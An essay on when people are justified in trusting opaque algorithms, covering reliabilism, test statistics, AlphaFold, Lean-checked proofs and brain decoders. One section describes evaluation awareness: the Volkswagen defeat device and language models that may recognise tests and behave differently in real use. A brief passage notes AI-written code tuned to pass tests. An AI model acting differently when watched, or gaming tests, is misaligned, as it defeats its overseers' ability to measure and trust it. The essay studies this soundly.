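The argument starts from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that produces mostly true beliefs. Someone who sees a cow in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. Durán and Formanek add that people can show a program to be reliable without seeing inside it, for instance by comparing its results with measurements. If both claims are true, a person with good evidence that a program is reliable can be justified in relying on it while knowing almost nothing about its steps.

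*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the argument to an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program gets doses right most of the time. But a run of correct answers could be luck. A program that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get ten out of ten right about once in a thousand attempts, and it would still have only an even chance of getting the eleventh right. A reliable program with the same record would be more likely to get the next answer right.

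On Goldman's theory, a hospital that bought the program on a hunch would be justified in trusting its doses as long as the program happened to be reliable. But justified reliance also requires a good reason to expect correct doses. So the argument depends mostly on whether people can show that a program is reliable without knowing how it works.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that looking inside a system would help less than people expect, because saliency maps and similar explanations come from a second program, which the doctor must also trust and which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to relying on such explanations alone, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to need no second program, such as a scoring rule that fits on a card.

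### What counts as evidence

Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence, or "reliability indicators". One is verification and validation. Developers verify the chemotherapy program by comparing its answers with known solutions, and validate it by comparing its answers with patient data. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes to arbitrary details of the model. If rounding the patient's weight differently doubled the dose, that dose would be an artefact of the program. The other two are the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the judgement of experts.

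Durán's *Beyond transparency* cites the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, as an example of a program that lacked this kind of support. The machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to stop the beam when the software failed.

Durán also insists that accuracy is not enough. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and it was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But that difference may have been in facial expression, since Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses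 of data, pointed out that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly. Ratti uses the term "shortcuts" for such errors, in which a network scores well by using features of the data that have little to do with what it is supposed to detect.

Durán thinks the problem was that nothing connected the network to any research on crime. He now requires three types of evidence: good technical performance, a connection to established scientific concepts and theories, and scrutiny by scientists and other people affected. This makes computational reliabilism more plausible but also brings it closer to the view it opposes. To find out whether the network relied on smiles, for example, a critic would have to learn something about what it responded to.

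IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, often disagreed with local doctors when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it. Durán takes this as a sign that a program may be reliable only in the setting for which its developers built it. He acknowledges that he has no complete answer to how people should weigh conflicting indicators. If a program had an excellent test score but a hospital's oncologists distrusted it, the hospital could not use the theory to decide which should count for more.

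### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that counting correct results leaves out how bad the wrong ones are. Suppose a face-recognition program has identified thousands of suspects correctly and then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its success rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thought that one such error, which he called statistically insignificant but serious, could be enough for us to stop judging the program reliable.

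The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance software failed. A value for the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

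Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a serious problem and responds by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If an error does not recur when the program runs again under similar conditions, users may attribute it to bad luck and keep trusting the program. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic, and users should find out what was wrong with their evidence of reliability.

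The evidence may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition program tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks, so users should suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or the developers fix the program. The evidence may also be of the wrong kind, like Wu and Zhang's accuracy score, and users have to replace it once something better is available. Some evidence may also be missing. NarxCare, which estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids, flagged a woman as a possible drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had tested for this, so Durán relies on doctors to check such results against the patient's history and on public debate to expose the gap.

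Rerunning the program is a poor way to sort a neural network's errors, because many trained networks always give the same output for the same input. An error will therefore recur even if it affects only that one case. Testers would learn more by changing the case slightly. Durán's other proposals are sensible, but they mostly deal with how users should revise their trust after an error. Border guards can see travellers' masks, but no one thought of the pets until the program had harmed somebody.

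Humphreys's objection is easier to answer if reliability is always relative to a purpose. A program that misidentifies one face in 100,000 may be good enough to sort holiday photographs but not to convict anyone. The police would have to decide what error rate they could accept and check whether the program's record meets it.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the clean record to be the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

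After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the system a million times a day, it could therefore fail up to 1,000 times a day without contradicting the test. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show it. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1%.

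Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A record without such failures would have to cover three billion hours to support this, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand. Engineers therefore cannot establish such a rate by testing alone, and also have to use what they know about the design, for example that a second computer will take over if the first one stops. Nobody can make this kind of argument about the inside of a network whose parts have no known functions, though engineers can still add a backup outside it.

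The bound also assumes that each trial provides new information. If 3,000 clean scans come from 30 patients and each patient's scans are nearly identical, the test is closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

### When a system can tell a test from real use

Even a very long record supports reliance only if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. It may behave differently because of distribution shift, or because it responds to signs that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test 3,000 times and recorded a pass each time. Researchers at West Virginia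 University found the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A language model could learn something similar in training without anyone intending it, because test questions often differ from ordinary requests in their wording or format. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. The benchmark measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is, so developers can find out which of their tests are too obvious.

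*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on the activations of each of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance). A score of 0.7 means that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of one test prompt and one real prompt 70% of the time. These results show that the activations contain information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but not that the models behave differently because of it. The probes may also have picked up differences in style that have no effect on the answers.

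Developers already have to account for the problem. The same study describes how an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The model had mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test cases as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of the cases it treats as real. In a test of 3,000 cases, it will treat about 30 as real, and the chance that it fails on none of them is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The testers would probably see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. In real use the rate would be 1%, or 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day.

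Nearly all additional tests of the same kind would be wasted. Testers can instead make their cases harder to distinguish from real requests, or sample the system's behaviour in actual use, as the researchers did with the cars. Sampling real use gives better evidence, but any failures it finds have already affected someone.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Until then, doctors and patients relied on aspirin because it helped.

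The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report* that medicine should not reject accurate programs merely because nobody can explain them. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors also prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although it is still uncertain why it works. London thinks that careful trials justify such treatments, and that explanations are often a worse guide because medical theories are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

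A trial of two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, supports him. Patients who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. The drugs suppress these heartbeats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. Researchers then gave one of the drugs to about half of nearly 1,500 patients and a placebo to the rest. After about ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo.

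However, a good drug trial provides much stronger evidence than most learned models have. Researchers randomly assign patients to treatments and record what happens to them, whereas developers of a medical program may only have compared its answers with old records. A program's accuracy can also depend on a hospital's scanners or record-keeping, while an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere. London's argument therefore applies best to programs that researchers have tested on patients in the hospitals that will use them.

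Aspirin also shows the limits of a good record. It had been in use for about eighty years before researchers connected it, around 1980, with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Understanding how aspirin works helped scientists design painkillers meant to be easier on the stomach, but it did not make trials unnecessary. Merck withdrew one of these painkillers, Vioxx, in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks.

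According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin replies to defenders of opaque models that developers can usually build an interpretable model of similar accuracy if they put in more work and expert knowledge. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found that three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

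Readable models can reveal errors that a good record does not. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a model made of readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern appeared because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they could not detect.

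Patients with asthma did die less often in those hospitals, so testing the prediction on held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. The prediction would have become dangerous only once doctors used it to decide whom to send home. A randomised trial might have revealed the problem, but only after patients had been harmed.

Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI in medicine. Their objection assumes that opaque models are substantially better, which Rudin disputes. She seems to be right about many predictions made from a table of meaningful facts, such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses. Her case is weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. If an interpretable model does equally well, a hospital has no good reason to choose the opaque one.

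A system's reliability also does not determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Given the same warning, one doctor might start antibiotics immediately to reduce the danger from infection, while another might wait for symptoms to avoid unnecessary side effects. A more accurate prediction would narrow the disagreement, but it would not settle how much risk of infection or side effects is acceptable.

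### AlphaFold's record

Rudin's reply has less force where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate, as in predicting the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and determining a single shape in the laboratory can take years. By 2020, researchers had determined about 170,000. Google DeepMind trained a neural network, AlphaFold, on known structures and has since used it to predict more than 200 million. Its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

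The best early evidence for AlphaFold came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not published, or are about to determine. Teams predict the shapes from the amino acid sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. This is stricter than an ordinary held-out test, because the developers cannot have seen the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard around 90 as roughly comparable with laboratory methods.

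However, AlphaFold's contest results covered only 87 domains, parts of proteins that fold more or less independently. Even if it had predicted all of them correctly, the 3/n bound would have allowed a failure rate of up to about 3.4%, or nearly 7 million of the 200 million structures. The domains were also not a random sample of the world's proteins, because they came from proteins that laboratories had chosen and managed to analyse.

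AlphaFold partly makes up for this by giving each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how well the predicted structure around it matches the real one. In its predictions for human proteins, 36% of amino acids scored above 90 and another 22% between 70 and 90. A biologist can use the parts with high scores and ignore the rest. But the scores are also predictions, and some are wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory data and estimated that about a tenth of those with the highest confidence contained errors too large for detailed work such as drug design.

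Newer programs also predict how a protein binds to other molecules, but they can fail simple physical tests. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the pocket where the protein CDK2 holds the molecule ATP. In one test, they replaced the pocket's amino acids with the smallest one, glycine, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another, they used a bulky amino acid that should leave no room for ATP. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs mostly still placed ATP in the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

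The programs had probably learned that ATP belongs in proteins resembling CDK2 without learning what holds it there. The altered proteins were artificial, and Masters and colleagues judged the predictions by physical reasoning, not by measuring new structures, so these failures do not show that the programs are unreliable for natural proteins. They are more worrying for a drug designer who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, because the correct answer then depends on the contacts between the drug and the protein.

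### Whether a prediction can be knowledge

Scientists routinely use AlphaFold's predicted protein structures without testing them first. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether these predictions give them knowledge of the proteins' shapes, and presents three plausible claims that conflict: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; that an untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge; and that nothing can be scientific knowledge if no human can access it.

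The paper defends the second claim by comparing AlphaFold's predictions with a lottery. Someone who knows that one ticket in a million wins does not know that her own ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will. Likewise, scientists may know that paracetamol lowers fever in most patients without knowing that it will work for a particular patient. The paper rejects the third claim so that AlphaFold's predictions can still count as knowledge. It suggests that AlphaFold embodies a principle of protein folding, and that science as a social institution can know this principle even if no scientist does.

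The weak point is the assumption that AlphaFold has found such a principle. The paper acknowledges that AlphaFold may use shortcuts unrelated to how proteins fold, but does not pursue the question. The CDK2 tests make shortcuts more likely, at least in the newer programs. It would be simpler to give up the second claim. Laboratory instruments also have error rates, yet scientists say they know what a well-tested instrument has measured. The lottery comparison is imperfect too, because every ticket has the same chance of winning, whereas AlphaFold's confidence scores vary from protein to protein.

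Mizrahi takes the opposite view in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, where he argues that scientists may use opaque systems to come up with ideas but not to justify them. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of benzene after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream was not evidence for the ring, and Mizrahi thinks an answer from AlphaFold is not evidence either until scientists have tested it by transparent methods. He also points out that AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein reaches it.

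Mizrahi is right about explanation, but the comparison with a dream fails. He says that Kekulé's dream does not count because dreams are not a reliable method. AlphaFold has passed blind tests, so by the same reasoning its predictions should count as some evidence. How much evidence a scientist needs depends on what she will do next. If she uses a predicted shape to choose molecules for laboratory tests, an error will waste her time and money, but the tests will probably expose it. If she publishes the shape as established fact, other scientists may build on it for years without checking.

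### Agreement between independent methods

Scientists can never check some results against a known answer. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but its data have large gaps, so very different images of a black hole can fit the same observations. Imaging programs fill the gaps by assuming, for example, that the image is smooth. Astronomers therefore ran several programs with many settings. They accepted the bright ring because it was largely stable across methods, but did not trust the bright spots on the ring, which moved between versions.

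Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could add an opaque program to this process without having to explain how it works. They would need to train it on a wide range of possible images, keep track of biases and test it first on objects they already know. For a new discovery, the program's results would also have to agree with those of independent methods.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. If two methods each go wrong in 10% of cases for unrelated reasons, both will go wrong in only 1%. But if they learned from the same faulty simulations, they may go wrong in the same cases. One imaging program, PRIMO, learned from more than 30,000 simulated snapshots of black holes. Yet for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation that astronomers have tried matches all eleven observations they used as tests. Similarly, in cosmology, a network could estimate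 the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, but failed on galaxies from a different simulation.

Another group of astronomers could check an opaque program's results more directly. They trained the program to find asteroid trails in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and it reported 2,487 new ones. The astronomers examined these and confirmed 1,701. Leaving almost a third unconfirmed would be a poor record for a program whose answers nobody checks, but this one had reduced a huge archive to a few thousand images, few enough for people to examine.

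## Checking an answer without following how it was found

The astronomers who searched the Hubble archive looked at every trail their program reported, so they did not have to rely on its track record. People can do this whenever an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a program reports that 8051 = 83 × 97. Someone trying the prime numbers in order would fail 22 times before reaching 83, but one multiplication confirms the answer however the program found it, even if it guessed.

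We then trust the multiplication instead of the program. A program that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can still be useful, because we can throw away its wrong answers. It also matters less whether the program behaves differently when it detects a test, since we check the answers it gives in real use.

However, a check covers only the claim it tests. If the program reports that 8053 has no factors except 1 and itself, no single multiplication will confirm this. We would have to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89, or ask for more elaborate evidence. The astronomers had a similar problem, because they could not tell from the reported trails which ones the program had missed.

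### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians usually find a proof easier to check than to discover, but a referee may need months to check a long one and still miss a mistake. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs mechanically. To use Lean, one of the best known, someone has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language where every expression has exactly one meaning.

Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. Lean's library defines a number n as even if there is a number r such that n = r + r. So a = s + s and b = t + t for some numbers s and t, and we have to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. The number s + t works, because (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t). This equation follows from the rules for rearranging sums, which the library derives from the definition of addition.

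Instead of writing out all these steps by hand, a mathematician can use search programs to fill the gaps or have a language model write the whole file. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of the completed proof follows by a fixed set of logical rules. A faulty search program may waste time, but the kernel will reject any invalid step, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a neural network wrote the proof.

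In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was no. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on it, exchanged 2.7 million messages and had a proof after 88 hours. A second model took another 17 hours to write a Lean proof, so the theorem can be checked without reading the messages.

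### What Lean leaves unchecked

The kernel can check only what people give it. An author can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", or add an assumption of her own as an axiom. Lean can list both, but somebody has to read the list. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* had found no announcement that any outsider had compiled the Navier–Stokes code on a clean system, gone through its axioms and imported files, and confirmed that it proves what the Clay Institute asked for.

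Lean's definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives, so a theorem with subtraction may not mean what the same formula means in a textbook. A definition can even accidentally describe something impossible, such as a number that is both even and odd. The kernel would then accept a proof of any statement about all such numbers, because no counterexample exists.

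A correctly proved theorem may also not be the one people wanted. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. This is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page proof private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct. They later released the Lean code and then the manuscript. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, points out that the official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other results come with it, and argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. If so, Lean has correctly checked the answer to an easier question. Running the code again would not settle this, because the dispute is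 about whether the code matches a problem stated in words.

The kernel could contain an error, but its programmers have kept it small enough for people to read. Others have written independent versions, so a suspicious user can run the same proof through two of them. People who rely on Lean therefore still have to understand a short program with published rules, but not a network with billions of weights.

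### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Mathematicians normally read a proof in prose and formulas, even if there is a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a successful check in Lean may be no evidence that the written proof is right. Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A student who had written the faulty proof, and saw only that Lean accepted the translation, would have concluded that her proof was correct.

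Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, because it relies on a different infinite series. The paper and the code also give different bounds for an effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

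Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The difference matters mainly to mathematicians who want to build on the paper, because anyone who uses the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a statement that the cited Lean theorem does not establish.

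The same paper also shows that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but people can still compare one paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Authors can also warn readers of differences between the two. The supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which deals with a related set of equations, explains that its Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and differs from it at others.

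### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians were arguing about proofs that nobody could follow decades before Lean existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colours. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map can, so the smallest map that needs five cannot exist. A computer took more than a thousand hours to do this second step, and no one could repeat its work by hand.

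The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is right. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof, so he thought mathematicians had accepted the theorem partly on experimental evidence. But surveyable proofs can be wrong too. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the same theorem in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

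Referees had similar trouble with Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After several years, a panel of twelve was 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Proof assistants have since removed most of the doubt in both cases, though they have not made either proof easier for a person to survey. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem, including the calculations, in 2005, and Hales's team did the same for the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

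The mathematician William Thurston thought this did not address the main problem. In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", he wrote that the controversy over the four colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. He thought that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do this.

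He drew on his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up in a form that others found hard to absorb. Mathematicians began to leave the field, although it still had plenty of interesting questions. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas and their background, and other people joined in.

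Someone who only wants to use the four colour theorem can apply it in a proof of her own without knowing why it holds. Thurston's argument is stronger for a whole field than for a single theorem, because a field needs people who can see which question to ask next. Mathematicians may also be able to extract ideas from a machine's proof afterwards, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero, but that takes further work.

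### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, in a post called "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they contain claimed progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Those problems would help show how capable the model is, though nobody needs them to check a proof.

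About 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to the repository figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That would be some 156 results if each of the 372 problems has one main result. OpenAI's smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results, all with Lean proofs. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not where its ideas came from, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

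OpenAI calls the October manuscripts raw research data and warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Soon afterwards, on 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors, but Infobae credits outside experts for the three withdrawals. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the share with errors could be much higher because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

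Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other readers could not get far enough to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

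Many mathematicians now make arguments close to Thurston's. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned in an open letter that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics (*AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Hindustan Times). After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to "a vision of science that centres human understanding" (*Mathematicians did not ask for this*, The Indian Express). But Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era.

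For the results with a Lean proof, this is mostly a dispute about what mathematics is for, provided that the formal statements match the intended theorems. The other manuscripts raise a more basic difficulty, because until someone formalises their proofs, experts cannot check the ones they cannot follow.

### From molecules to policies

*Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a model's proof attempts for ten research problems and notes that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In other fields, people can often test an answer directly. If a program predicts that a molecule will block a protein, a chemist can make the molecule and measure whether it does. This may take weeks, and a bad prediction wastes money, but the chemist does not need to know how the program made the prediction. Researchers need years of trials, however, to learn whether the molecule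 is safe for patients.

Code is quick to test but hard to test completely. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. Programmers therefore test a small sample, and code that an AI system has adjusted until it passes those tests may still fail on untested inputs. Programmers can sometimes prove in Lean that a program meets its specification, but they still have to check that the specification describes what users need.

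Nobody can check a storm forecast on the day it comes out, but the outcome is known within days, and forecasters can build up a record of their accuracy over many storms.

Long-range policy advice is much harder to check. Suppose a system recommends that a government raise the retirement age to 70 by 2060. The government can see the results only by following the advice, and even in 2060 it won't know how the country would have fared with the old retirement age. Comparisons with other countries will help a little, though those countries will differ in many other ways.

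Economists can check parts of the advice now, such as its population figures and arithmetic, and they can check its predictions for next year once that year is over. But the recommendation depends largely on assumptions about how people will live and work in the 2050s. The economists have to judge those assumptions by the reasons the system gives for them, which may not be the ones that produced the recommendation.

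## Reading the brain before understanding it

Someone who speaks through a brain implant can easily check its output, because he knows what he was trying to say. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and most people can no longer understand his speech. Electrodes in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, record the activity of nearby cells, and a computer turns that activity into words. The computer gets nearly all the words right, although neuroscientists still disagree about what cells in the motor cortex represent.

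"Reading a brain" can mean inferring from its activity what a person perceives, intends or tries to say, as a decoder does. It can also mean recording the brain's wiring diagram, which shows how its cells connect, in enough detail for a computer to simulate them. Harrell's decoder works without a wiring diagram, and the diagram alone would not be enough to work out what he wants to say.

### From adding arrows to training networks

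Chirimuuta describes how decoders of intended movement became more accurate and harder to understand. These programs use the firing rates of cells in the motor cortex to work out how a person or animal wants to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

The population vector algorithm, from 1986, assumes that every cell has a preferred direction. The cell fires fastest when the intended movement is in that direction, and its rate falls with the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions. To decode a movement, the program gives each cell an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the cell's firing rate minus its baseline rate, and adds up the arrows.

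Suppose a cell whose preferred direction is down fires 8 times a second above its baseline, and a cell whose preferred direction is left fires 4 times a second above its own. The arrows add up to 8 units down and 4 units left, so the decoded movement points about 27 degrees left of straight down (the angle whose tangent is 4/8). An engineer can see without calculating that faster firing by the "left" cell would turn the movement further left, so the decoder is intelligible in de Regt and Dieks's sense.

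It also falsely assumes that all cells follow the cosine rule and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. If there were two "down" cells, each firing 8 above its baseline, and still only one "left" cell, the arrows would add up to 16 down and 4 left. The decoded movement would be only 14 degrees left of straight down, although the person's intention had not changed. This bias does little harm when someone steers a cursor in real time, presumably because she sees the drift and corrects it.

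In 2006, researchers introduced a decoder based on the Kalman filter, which combines the latest firing rates with a prediction based on the movement so far. Suppose the filter predicts that the cursor will move at 10 cm per second, with a variance of 1, and the latest firing rates suggest 16, with a variance of 3. It gives the new reading a weight of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 and estimates the speed as 10 + 0.25 × (16 − 10) = 11.5 cm per second. This reduces the jitter that noisy readings cause. The relation between firing and movement is still a simple proportion, so an engineer can roughly predict what the decoder will do.

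The third kind of decoder is a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops that carry information from one moment to the next. Its builders assume nothing about what the cells represent. They train it on recorded activity paired with movements, and it can learn relations that are not proportional. David Sussillo and colleagues found that it brought the cursor to its target faster than a Kalman filter did. A later version, trained on months of recordings, also performed better when the cells' behaviour changed from day to day. But its builders could not say, even roughly, how the cells' firing related to the speed of an intended movement.

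### Whether the loss is permanent

Models of the visual system changed in a similar way. These are encoding models, which predict cells' activity from what an animal sees, whereas a decoder starts from the activity. The earliest ones add up the light falling on some parts of a cell's field of view, subtract the light falling on others, and convert the result into a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs. A second generation added simple formulas for how cells inhibit one another, but still failed on natural scenes.

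Neural networks then largely solved the problem. Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when they trained it only on random flicker, like the snow on an untuned television, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the earlier models could not do.

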